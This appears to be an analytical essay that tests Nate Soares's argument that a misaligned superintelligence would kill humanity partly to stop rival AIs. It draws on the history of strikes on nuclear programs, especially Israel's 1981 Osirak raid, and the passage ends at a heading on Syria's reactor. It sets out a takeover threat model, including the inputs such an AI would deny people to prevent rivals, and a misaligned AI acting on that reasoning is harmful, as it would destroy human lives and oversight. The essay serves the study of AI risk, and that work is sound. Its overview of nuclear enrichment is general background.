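# Strikes on weapons programs as a precedent for an AI preventing rival AIs

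## The argument about rival AIs, and how a weapons program works

Counterproliferation is the use of force, sabotage, denial of supplies or enforced inspection to stop or reverse another party's acquisition of a weapon. States have practised it against nuclear programs since the Second World War. They have bombed reactors, wrecked machinery, killed scientists and sent inspectors to dismantle programs, nearly always without killing whole populations. This history is relevant to the claim, made in the debate about artificial intelligence, that a sufficiently capable AI would kill humanity partly to stop people from building a second one.

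*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) gives a short version of the claim. Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. His post is about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. This AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and Soares assumes that it does not care at all whether people live.

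Soares expects such an AI to kill everyone mainly because it could use the matter and energy in living things, and the sunlight that keeps them warm, for something else. Rivals are an additional reason, since people who have just built one superintelligence could build another if the AI left them alone. Even if those people had no chance against the first AI themselves, the next one they built could be a problem for it.

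He compares killing people with two alternatives. One is to build all of the AI's infrastructure to withstand whatever superintelligence people produced next. The other is surveillance, which he discusses in a footnote, asking, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Killing people seems far easier to him than "pervasive monitoring" good enough to catch and stop their work on a competitor, since the people being monitored would be trying to subvert it.

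That is all there is to it: a few sentences, with a "seems" and a "sounds" and no estimate of what either course would cost. Soares is open about this and describes the post as a collection of familiar points. The steps still need spelling out, though, because people who reject the argument reject different parts of it. It has four premises:

1. People whom the AI leaves alone could build another superintelligence.
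2. That second AI would be a real rival, strong enough to threaten the first one's control or take a share of its resources.
3. Preventing this without mass killing (killing a large share of humanity) would cost the AI more than killing would.
4. The AI has no sufficient reason to pay the difference.

It is hard to deny that people could build another superintelligence if nothing else has changed, since they would still have the knowledge and the factories. Whether it would be a real rival depends on the first AI's head start. A newcomer would be a greater threat to an AI that finished training last month than to one that has spent ten years improving itself and taking over industry, which may have little to fear. Soares claims only that the next superintelligence "could in principle be a problem", which is weaker than the argument needs.

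A few symbols help to keep premises 3 and 4 apart. Let M be what it costs the AI to police humanity, p the chance that a rival gets through anyway, and L the AI's loss if one does. Let K be the cost of killing a large share of humanity, and q the chance that a rival appears even so, perhaps because survivors build it. Premise 3 is then the claim that

M + pL > K + qL

Let V be whatever the AI gains from people being alive, whether through their labor, through trade with them, or because it weakly prefers that they not die. Premise 4 is that V is smaller than the gap between the two sides.

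In his footnote, Soares expects M to be large because the monitoring has to reach everywhere, and p to stay uncomfortably high because clever people would be working to raise it. The history of counterproliferation is evidence about the same two quantities, so it bears mainly on premise 3. States have repeatedly faced opponents who wanted a weapon, knew roughly how to make it and hid the work. The resources those states used, and how often the programs survived, give some idea of how hard it is to police determined people while leaving nearly all of them alive.

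The history is much less useful for the other terms. States have not tried to end weapons programs by exterminating the societies behind them, so it provides no measurements of K or q. It doesn't determine V either, because states had reasons for restraint (law, conscience, fear of retaliation) that an AI might lack. Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Ryan Greenblatt, three researchers who take the prospect of an AI takeover seriously, mainly dispute premise 4, arguing that sparing people would require so little of a very powerful AI that even a weak reason to do so could be enough. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt concedes that killing many people might help an AI keep power if it lacked total dominance.

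Even a decisive refutation of premise 3 would not affect Soares's resource argument, because an AI that could police humanity with little effort might still want the Earth's atoms. The refutation would remove one reason for killing people, the one that would apply even to an AI with no use for those atoms.

### What a nuclear weapon takes

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), a study for the US Congress, divides making a nuclear weapon into three stages. A state first produces fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. It then builds a device around that material, and finally fits the device to a missile, aircraft or other means of delivery.

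The first stage, obtaining fissile material, is the hardest. The Office of Technology Assessment called it the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries, taking cost, resources and the risk of discovery together. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, revised 2024) likewise treats the lack of usable material as the main constraint on building weapons. Fissile material is therefore the classic chokepoint, an input that a program needs and cannot quickly replace.

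A bomb requires only a small amount of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear material around the world, uses a unit called the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. A person could lift either amount, so a state that wants to stop a program is much more likely to succeed by targeting the plants that make the material than by targeting the material itself.

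Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a weapons program makes it by putting uranium in a nuclear reactor, where some of the common isotope, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. (Isotopes are forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons.) For weapons, operators prefer to remove the fuel after a short time, before too much of the less convenient plutonium isotopes builds up. The used fuel is dangerously radioactive, and a second plant has to extract the plutonium from it chemically, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry is well established, but the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that the work needs heavy shielding and remotely operated equipment.

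One route to a nuclear weapon is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction. Ordinary power reactors run on fuel at 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90 percent or more. Because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. It usually does this with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders full of uranium in gaseous form. The heavier atoms drift toward the wall, and the machine draws off a stream slightly richer in the lighter ones. One centrifuge enriches the uranium very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them, with each stage feeding the next.

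The percentages can mislead, since 4 percent sounds a long way from 90. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238, and suppose that the plant loses none of the 7:

| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms still present | Uranium-238 atoms removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent (natural) | 993 | 0 |
| 4 percent (reactor fuel) | 168 | 825 |
| 20 percent | 28 | 965 |
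| 90 percent (weapons) | about 1 | about 992 |

By the time uranium is fit for a power reactor, the enrichment plant has removed more than four fifths of the atoms it would have to remove for a bomb. Real plants lose some uranium-235, and a count of atoms is only a rough guide to effort, but most of the effort still comes before the uranium reaches reactor grade. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a plant can easily more than double its output of weapon-grade material by starting from low-enriched instead of natural uranium. An attacker therefore has to consider stocks of partly enriched uranium as well as the enrichment machines.

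Designing and building the bomb is separate work from producing its fissile material, and is often done by different people in different places. A bomb has to bring its material together quickly and precisely enough for the chain reaction to run before the bomb blows itself apart. That takes conventional explosives or propellant, electronics to fire them, a source of neutrons to start the reaction and a surrounding layer that reflects neutrons back. The simplest design, used in the Hiroshima bomb, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Plutonium needs a harder method, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere evenly from all sides. Plutonium is therefore harder than uranium to turn into a working bomb, although it is easier to separate than uranium-235.

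Design work gives outsiders less to see or strike. The basic principles have been public for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could be confident in an unsophisticated bomb without a nuclear test, and that a first-generation weapon didn't require the advanced computers of the day. Experienced people matter, mostly because they can steer a program away from designs that won't work. Without them a program takes longer, but dedicated research can eventually fill the gap.

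### One large target or many small ones

The choice of route largely determines how vulnerable a program is to a strike. A reactor is a single installation on a fixed site, and its builder can't usefully split the core among several buildings. It takes years to build, and when it runs at any scale it has to shed a lot of heat. It produces no plutonium until it runs, and destroying it closes the plutonium route until somebody builds another.

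Centrifuges are small and interchangeable, so losing a hundred of them reduces a program's output without ending it. The program can split them among several halls or put them underground, and it can keep spares elsewhere. If the workshops that make the parts survive, it can build replacements. The Office of Technology Assessment expected modern centrifuges to allow small, efficient and relatively cheap plants that would be "difficult to detect remotely".

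That judgement dates from 1993, and satellite imagery is much better now. But knowledge of centrifuges has spread since then. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites illicit transfers of enrichment technology from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran. A state can also find a plant without remote detection, through an informant inside the program or access to its purchase orders.

Iraq is an early example of how confident assessments of what a rival has can be wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, an old method that other countries had mostly abandoned. Western intelligence agencies did not know about the effort. Inspectors later dug up some of the equipment, which Iraq had buried in the desert.

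But secrecy makes a weapons program more expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that, without international controls, the cheapest open program producing one bomb a year would cost about $200 million at the prices of the time. A larger clandestine program could cost $2 billion to $10 billion and might still fail or be discovered. Iraq spent many billions, partly on concealment and duplicate facilities. Forcing a program to hide therefore slows it down, even if nobody finds it. This matters for Soares's argument because monitoring that misses some attempts can still make every attempt slower and more expensive.

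Two standing systems make a weapons program harder. The first is safeguards, under which the IAEA uses declarations, seals, cameras and visits to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The Office of Technology Assessment thought safeguards worked well for declared reactors but much less well against secret plants, since the treaty gave inspectors no "hunting license" to look for them. Most members have since signed an additional agreement under which the agency also looks for undeclared activity.

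The other system is export control. Supplier countries began to coordinate limits on nuclear exports in 1975, the year after India set off a nuclear explosion. After 1991 they extended the limits to many goods with civilian uses, such as precision machine tools. Buying a complete enrichment plant became very hard, but parts remained easier to get, and some countries learned to build their own equipment from them.

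### What AI development takes

An AI program has its own required inputs, and an AI that wanted to prevent rivals would have to deny people at least one of them.

- Chips: specialized processors supply the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run AI models, and a highly specialized industry, with Taiwan at its center, makes the advanced ones.
- Data centers: these buildings hold the chips in great numbers, together with the cooling and the connections that let them work as one machine.
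- Electricity: a data center needs a large and steady supply, from the grid or from power plants of its own.
- Model weights: the product of training is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.
- Methods: developers need algorithms and practical know-how about training, which exist in published papers, in private code and in people's memories.
- People: researchers and engineers devise the methods and keep the whole system running.

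*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with uranium because both are physical inputs that states can count, track and withhold. The paper is about governments restraining other governments and terrorists, but an AI restraining people would care about the same inputs. The comparison works well for chips but poorly for model weights, which are files and, unlike plutonium, trivial to copy. The inputs also differ widely in how exposed they are to an attacker.

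### The methods states have used

States have gone after nuclear programs in four main ways, and each suits a different part of the program.

Bombing suits large fixed installations. Most such raids are preventive strikes, meant to stop a capability that does not yet exist, whereas a preemptive strike responds to an attack that seems imminent. Sabotage targets machinery and supplies, and sometimes the victim does not realize that the damage was deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to treat each other's AI projects in much this way, and they cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as the model. Killing scientists is meant to remove expertise, the one input that bombing a factory may leave intact. Inspection and dismantlement cover everything that inspectors can reach. Inspectors count the material, destroy or seal the equipment, and keep coming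 back. This method is the closest of the four to the "pervasive monitoring" in Soares's footnote, and it has usually required either the inspected state's consent or heavy pressure on it.

Air raids on weapons programs kill workers and soldiers, assassins kill bystanders along with their targets, and a strike can widen into a war. It would be wrong to dismiss these deaths or to confuse them with mass killing. A war that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, and it would kill about one in eight thousand of the people now alive. Soares's argument is about a case in which so few people remain, if any, that they cannot build anything.

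A brutal way of preventing rival AIs would count against premise 3 just as a humane one would. If an AI could keep people from building a competitor by bombing chip factories and killing some thousands of engineers, and this left the AI better off than killing most of humanity would, then premise 3 would be false, however terrible the policing was for those who lived under it.

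## How the success of an attack is measured

A successful attack on a weapons program can mean that the attack destroyed its target, that it delayed the program, or that the state ended up without the weapon. One can happen without the others, because attackers may destroy a building that the program didn't need, and a state may give up its program years after a raid for unrelated reasons.

Soares's argument depends on p, the chance that a rival gets through. Delaying a rival, rather than stopping it permanently, can be enough for an attacker who can strike again or who uses the time to become much stronger. Most of the research on attacks is about delay.

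### Net delay

A satellite photograph can usually show whether a building is still standing. It is harder to establish how long an attack delayed the program, because the target state reacts. It may decide the program is no longer worth pursuing, or it may put far more money and people into it. Net delay is the time an attack adds to a program after accounting for any extra effort the attack provokes.

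Let W be the work remaining before the attack and r the amount of work the program completes in a year. Let D be the work that the attack destroys, which the program has to do again, and r' the yearly pace afterwards. Without the attack the weapon is W/r years away, and with it (W + D)/r' years away. So

net delay = (W + D)/r' − W/r

This formula is only an illustration, and none of the researchers discussed below uses it. Suppose that a program has 10 units of work left and completes 1 a year (W = 10, r = 1), and that an attack destroys 3 units (D = 3). The result depends on what happens to the pace:

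| Pace after the attack (r') | Years until the weapon | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 | 16 years |
| 1 | 13 | 3 years |
| 1.3 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 6.5 | −3.5 years |

If a state is ten years from a weapon, an attack that destroys three years of work delays the weapon by three years, provided the pace of work doesn't change. If the pace doubles after the attack, the state gets its weapon three and a half years sooner than it would have without the attack. The break-even point is r'/r = 1 + D/W, where r and r' are the pace before and after the attack, D is the work destroyed, and W is the work that remained before the attack. In this example the ratio is 1.3, so the attack is counterproductive if the pace rises by more than 30 percent.

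The break-even point depends on how far along the program is. With the same 3 units destroyed, it falls to 1.1 if 30 units of work remained, and rises to 2 if only 3 remained. When a weapon is decades away, even a small increase in effort has time to outweigh the damage. The stage of a program also affects how the state reacts, so this calculation alone is not enough to argue against striking early.

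In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security, 2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer of the Norwegian Defence University College expects attacks on programs that have barely started to reduce the risk of nuclear proliferation, attacks on the most advanced programs to increase it, and attacks on those in between to have mixed results. A state that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find foreign suppliers willing to help again. A state that can already make its own fissile material will rebuild faster, and it has officials and institutions with a stake in continuing. She calls this a plausible hypothesis, which seems right, since she counts only three attacks that were aimed narrowly at nuclear facilities and were not part of a wider war against the target's territory.

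Attackers also have to guess at most of the quantities in the formula. The political scientist Dan Reiter gives examples of wrong estimates in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (2006). In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union could not build a nuclear weapon before mid-1951, but the first Soviet test came the next month. The day before China's first test, in 1964, the agency was expecting one within six to eight months. Even in hindsight, estimates of how much longer Iraq would have needed to build a nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War began range from six months to several years. After an attack, nobody can observe how fast the program would have progressed without it.

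The formula also covers only one program, but an attack that delays one program can make later ones harder to stop, because other governments learn from it. Reiter argues that after Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, states with weapons programs became more likely to disperse, bury and duplicate their facilities. By 1993 the US Air Force opposed striking North Korea's program because American intelligence might not know about important parts of it.

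### Which programs states have attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examine when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. They began collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. Their data cover 1941 to 2000 and include both wartime and peacetime attacks.

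Attacks that governments considered but did not carry out are harder to classify. Fuhrmann and Kreps accepted three kinds of evidence: a leader or cabinet-level official authorized force but no attack followed; a government asked another to help it attack a third country; or a leader or cabinet-level official argued for a strike in private deliberations. Including these cases gives them more data and lets them study programs that escaped attack.

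Few attacks are available to study. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941, and those he describes against states without nuclear weapons targeted the programs of just four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several were repeat attacks on the same site. The Allies returned more than once to attack a plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German program, and Iraq repeatedly bombed a nuclear power station that Iran was building at Bushehr.

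The attacks that governments considered and dropped involve a wider range of countries. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility in 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. The Kennedy administration's options against China included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs.

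Fuhrmann and Kreps found three things that made a state more likely to attack a program or seriously consider it: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government there, and foreign policy interests that diverged from the target's. In their statistical model, the coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the strength of the effect is quite uncertain. Fox and colleagues (2020) got the same figures when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, which confirms the computation but doesn't test the judgements that went into the data.

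The pair found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This seems inconsistent with some of the histories Fuhrmann recounts. Indian officials held off from attacking Kahuta partly because they feared condemnation, and American officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. There have been so few attacks that a statistical analysis could easily miss a real deterrent effect.

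### Whether the attacks caused delay

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It counts state-sanctioned force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program as an attack if the attacker intended to delay the bomb. The paper considers an attack successful only if it delayed the target state's ability to build a bomb, so accurate bombing alone does not count as success.

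An attack can delay a program directly, by destroying something the program must replace, or indirectly, by changing how other people behave. For example, an attack can stigmatize a program and make foreign companies and governments wary of it. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, cite France, a critical supplier to Iraq before the 1981 raid, which they say refused to help the Iraqi program afterwards. In the formula, D is the direct effect, and the loss of a supplier lowers r'. Indirect effects can also help the target. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a successful raid may drive the program underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security.

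Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that the peacetime attacks delayed the programs, but only modestly. Attacks during wars were less effective because the attackers missed their targets or did not know where the important facilities were. The delays came when attackers struck well before a nuclear threat was imminent, which is when they have the least justification under international law.

The peacetime finding rests on two cases, Israel's raids on one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. Kreps and Fuhrmann do not count the American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as peacetime attacks, although there was no full-scale war at the time. This is defensible, since the strikes grew out of the Gulf War and the inspections that followed it, but adding even one case to the two could change the result considerably.

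Reiter is more pessimistic. He judges attacks on nuclear, chemical and biological programs by whether they *substantially* delayed the spread of such weapons, and concludes that limited strikes generally have not. Often the target was far from having a weapon. German scientists had made errors that would probably have kept them from building a bomb during the war even without the attacks in Norway. In 1998 the United States fired missiles at an alleged chemical weapons plant in Sudan, on weak evidence that the plant was connected to such weapons. Reiter also counts the 1993 and 1998 strikes on Iraq as attacks on a dormant program, where r was already zero and there was no completion date to delay.

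His other explanation is that targeted countries prepare for attacks. In 1991 the American-led coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraqi nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Reiter says the attacks generally hit their targets, whereas Fuhrmann says many bombs missed. They agree that Iraq had facilities the coalition did not know about. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the air campaign "hit only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets" and left vast stores of chemical and biological weapons intact.

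The two scholars also disagree about the 1993 strike, which hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah. Fuhrmann says it significantly curtailed Iraq's effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. Reiter thinks the program was already dormant, which would make the damage mostly irrelevant. Both can be right if the strike destroyed equipment that Iraq had stopped using. Whether the strike counts as a success then depends on whether Iraq would have used that equipment again.

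Faulty intelligence caused many of the failures Reiter counts. Bombing the wrong factory shows little about the effect of bombing the right one, so his record probably understates what bombing can do to a correctly identified program. But a government deciding whether to attack can't ignore those cases, because it doesn't know beforehand whether its own intelligence is wrong. Intelligence also matters to Soares's argument, because destroying a known facility may take few resources, while finding out which facilities matter accounts for much of M, the cost of policing.

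Reiter treats wars to overthrow a government separately. Conquerors don't need to know in advance where every laboratory is, and a defeated ruler can't rebuild. Germany and Japan both had nuclear programs that ended with their defeat in 1945. But conquest takes far more lives and money than an air raid, and it can also be based on bad intelligence. The United States publicly justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing weapons programs that no longer existed. Reiter counts 2,205 American service members dead by January 2006 and $207.5 billion appropriated by Congress through 2005, but he doesn't count Iraqi deaths.

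### Why a success rate would mislead

Attacks look very effective in a crude comparison. Four countries had their programs attacked in the period Kreps and Fuhrmann studied. Germany, Iraq and Syria never built a bomb, and Iran had not built one when they published in 2011. Others seriously considered attacking China, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea but did not, and all four went on to build nuclear weapons.

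But governments chose their targets selectively. American officials held back from attacking North Korea in 1994 partly because they feared a general war, which by a 1995 estimate could have killed up to 100,000 Americans and cost up to $100 billion. They also worried that North Korea had hidden some of its facilities. Iraq and Syria, by contrast, each had one main chokepoint when Israel attacked, and according to Fuhrmann neither was on the verge of building a weapon. If attackers mostly pick programs that are easy to hit and far from completion, we should expect few of those programs to produce a bomb even if the attacks achieve nothing.

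The statistical support for the claim that attackers choose easy targets is mixed. *Unfair Fights*, a later study of rivals pursuing nuclear weapons, found preventive conflict most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state. But Fuhrmann notes that many of the practical considerations he discusses, including the chances of success and the costs of attacking, were statistically insignificant in his work with Kreps. The claim therefore rests more on individual histories than on the regressions.

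Selection could also make attacks look less effective than they are. States tend to attack programs run by enemies they have already fought, and those enemies may be unusually determined to get a weapon. An attack that fails to stop them might have worked on a less committed government. It's hard to say which bias is larger.

Many states that were never attacked also ended up without a bomb. Reiter cites a count of 21 states that have voluntarily abandoned nuclear weapons or the ambition to get them since 1945, many under international influence. So a state that was attacked and never built a bomb might have ended up without one anyway, as most states with nuclear ambitions do. The "four out of four" from the crude comparison therefore can't be used to estimate what attacks achieve, or how low p would be for an attacker who relied on them.

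Destruction is easier to measure. Both peacetime raids destroyed the reactors they targeted. Wartime attacks have no single success rate, because the rate depends on whether one counts bombs, raids or facilities, and on whether the total includes facilities the attacker did not know about.

Delay is the measure closest to what attackers usually want. By that measure, both peacetime attacks, on Iraq in 1981 and later on Syria, were modest successes according to Kreps and Fuhrmann's findings. Reiter, who wrote before the Syrian raid, denies that the attack on Iraq substantially delayed its program. The peacetime success rate is therefore two in two if the attack on Iraq counts as a success, and one in two if it doesn't.

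## Bombing a single reactor: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel carried out both peacetime raids, and each destroyed a reactor that had never run. Iraq responded by building a much larger program in secret. Syria is not known to have tried to replace its reactor.

### The reactor France sold to Iraq

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, but by 1971 it was considering nuclear weapons because it feared that Israel had them. Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq began negotiating with France in late 1974 for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that runs on natural uranium and is good at making plutonium. The reactor could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused to sell it, but in 1975 agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor for testing materials, with a smaller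 one beside it. The pair became known as Osirak.

Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that September that the purchase was the first real step toward "an Arab atomic weapon". Osirak was poorly suited to that purpose because its core sat in a pool of ordinary water, and reactors of that design have few neutrons to spare for turning uranium-238 into plutonium. To make a useful amount, the operators would have had to put 15 to 20 extra pieces of uranium into the core and surround it with a "blanket" of more uranium.

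Estimates of how much plutonium this would yield differed. The table gives the annual estimates that Reiter collects. The last column shows how many years it would take, at each rate, to produce 8 kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983, without a blanket | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
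| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a later defender of the raid | 25 kg | about 4 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than any of these. Shortly after the raid, it estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough material for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

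The reactor's fuel was a second worry. France had agreed to supply weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent uranium-235, and sent about 12 kilograms in 1980. That shipment held roughly 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of a significant quantity. France had tried to switch Iraq to a new fuel called Caramel, enriched to about 7 percent, too low for the core of a bomb. Iraq refused, and France gave way, largely because Caramel was not yet on the market.

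French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were due every two to four weeks, and Reiter thinks they would probably have had cameras in the pool once the reactor was running.

### The raid of June 1981

Israel had already tried to slow the project by other means. Reiter says Israeli agents set off the explosions that damaged the reactor's cores in France in April 1979, before delivery. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but the reactor survived. An air raid was still controversial within the Israeli government. The heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, pressed Prime Minister Menachem Begin to call it off.

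On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s attacked Osirak. In less than two minutes they destroyed the larger reactor, along with an experimental hall beneath it where Iraq might also have made some plutonium. All the Israeli pilots survived.

Reiter reports one death on the ground, that of a French technician, and gives no figure for Iraqi deaths. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear physicist, writes in his memoir that the other French staff had scheduled a meeting away from the site that day and tried desperately to keep their colleague from going to the reactor. This story has led to suspicions that France knew about the raid in advance, but other people in the field have questioned Hamza's reliability.

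The reactor had never run, so it held no highly radioactive used fuel for the bombs to scatter. The Israeli government gave this as a reason for attacking when it did, claiming that bombing a working reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, disputed that claim.

### Whether the raid kept Iraq from a bomb

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and many people credited the raid. Dick Cheney, then the American defense secretary, thanked the Israeli pilots for making "our job easier in Desert Storm". Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, later accepted that the raid only set Iraq back, but argued that this was enough because the war and the inspections that followed it ended the program before Iraq could catch up.

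Reiter thinks Tamsett's version is the best argued. Tamsett holds that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which caused supply and engineering problems that Iraq never overcame. He adds that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made it harder for the country to buy what it needed.

The political scientist Richard Betts titled his 2006 article on the subject "The Osirak Fallacy". Reiter's case against the raid starts with the reactor. Making enough plutonium there for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times, and each rod was about a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. The operators would also have had to shut the reactor down, falsify its records and use more fuel than research required. Reiter thinks the French or the IAEA would have noticed, and that France would then have stopped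 supplying fuel.

Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told Congress in 1981 that the inspections would fail. He and other critics pointed out that Iraq could invent a reason to keep inspectors away, as it had for several months after an Iranian raid in 1980. It could also black out the cameras, using the war as an excuse, and process material between visits. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site throughout the 1980 episode, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

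This reply depends heavily on the French. Iraq had agreed to have French technicians at Osirak only until 1989, and France would have had to give up a valuable customer once it caught Iraq cheating. France's record suggests that it might well have done so. It had refused to sell Iraq the gas-graphite reactor, and it later declined to rebuild Osirak even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

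### The secret program that followed

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had jailed in 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and should build it in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, which let IAEA inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build them with walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing.

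According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Hamza gave the same figures in a 2003 television interview, so they may well have come from him. They are undated and could compare the cost of one reactor project with the total for a decade of work. They support the claim that the program became much bigger but don't show how quickly it grew.

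Iraq never got another reactor. In 1985 it began Project 182, a secret plan for a plutonium-producing reactor that would have used pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from Osirak. The IAEA later found that the project had not progressed beyond theoretical studies. According to a source Reiter cites, Iraq more or less abandoned the project in 1988, partly because enrichment was competing for the same resources.

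Enrichment went better, thanks in part to centrifuge technology from West Germany. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. Jafar expected the plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995, counting the uranium it was enriching with electromagnets.

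By those dates, Iraq was two to four years from having the material when the war began, if everything went to plan. It also needed a working bomb design. Its scientists had not finished the explosive lenses for implosion or the neutron source, both of which a plutonium bomb would also have needed. Reiter therefore doubts that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1991 even if Osirak had survived and the inspectors had missed everything.

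### What the Iraqi sources support

Most of the newer evidence comes from Iraqis who worked on the program, and they agree most about the reactor. Imad Khadduri, a physicist, calls the idea of secretly making bomb plutonium there "delusional". Mahdi Obeidi, who later worked on the centrifuges, also doubted that it could produce material quickly. Hamza has been less consistent. In 1998 he and Albright wrote that the Iraqis had expected to evade the inspectors, but by 2003 he was saying that it would have been hard to cheat with that reactor. These men had reasons to play down what they were doing before 1981, but they made their own estimate of 2 kilograms a year in 1979, before the raid could have influenced it.

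They also provide good evidence that the raid strengthened Saddam's commitment. Jafar was released and received new orders within months of it. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on several new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. In her *International Security* brief, she adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain know-how in case it later acquired a better reactor free of inspection.

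It's less clear that Iraq had no weapons program before the raid. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam directly ordered his scientists to build a bomb, which would contradict Braut-Hegghammer, but Reiter's source is Hamza's memoir. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called Hamza a "professional liar", and Albright, Hamza's former co-author, came to believe that Hamza had exaggerated. Without Hamza's testimony, there is still Saddam's public remark of 1975. Iraq probably wanted a bomb and had done some preparatory work before the raid, but began an organized effort only after it.

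The Iraqi sources give little support to the view that the raid saved the coalition from a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991, but they don't establish that it brought an Iraqi bomb closer either. Whether it did depends on what Saddam would have done during eight years of war with Iran if Osirak had still been standing. He might have started a secret enrichment program anyway. Braut-Hegghammer seems about right in concluding that the raid had "mixed effects", creating the covert program but also pushing Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route.

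Monitoring of Iraq's nuclear program got worse after the raid, which is worrying for the argument about rival AIs. Many foreign technicians worked at Iraq's most important nuclear site before the raid, but ten years later outsiders didn't know about its most important sites. The raid lowered p, the chance that a rival gets through, for one reactor but may have raised it for the country as a whole.

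### The reactor at Al Kibar

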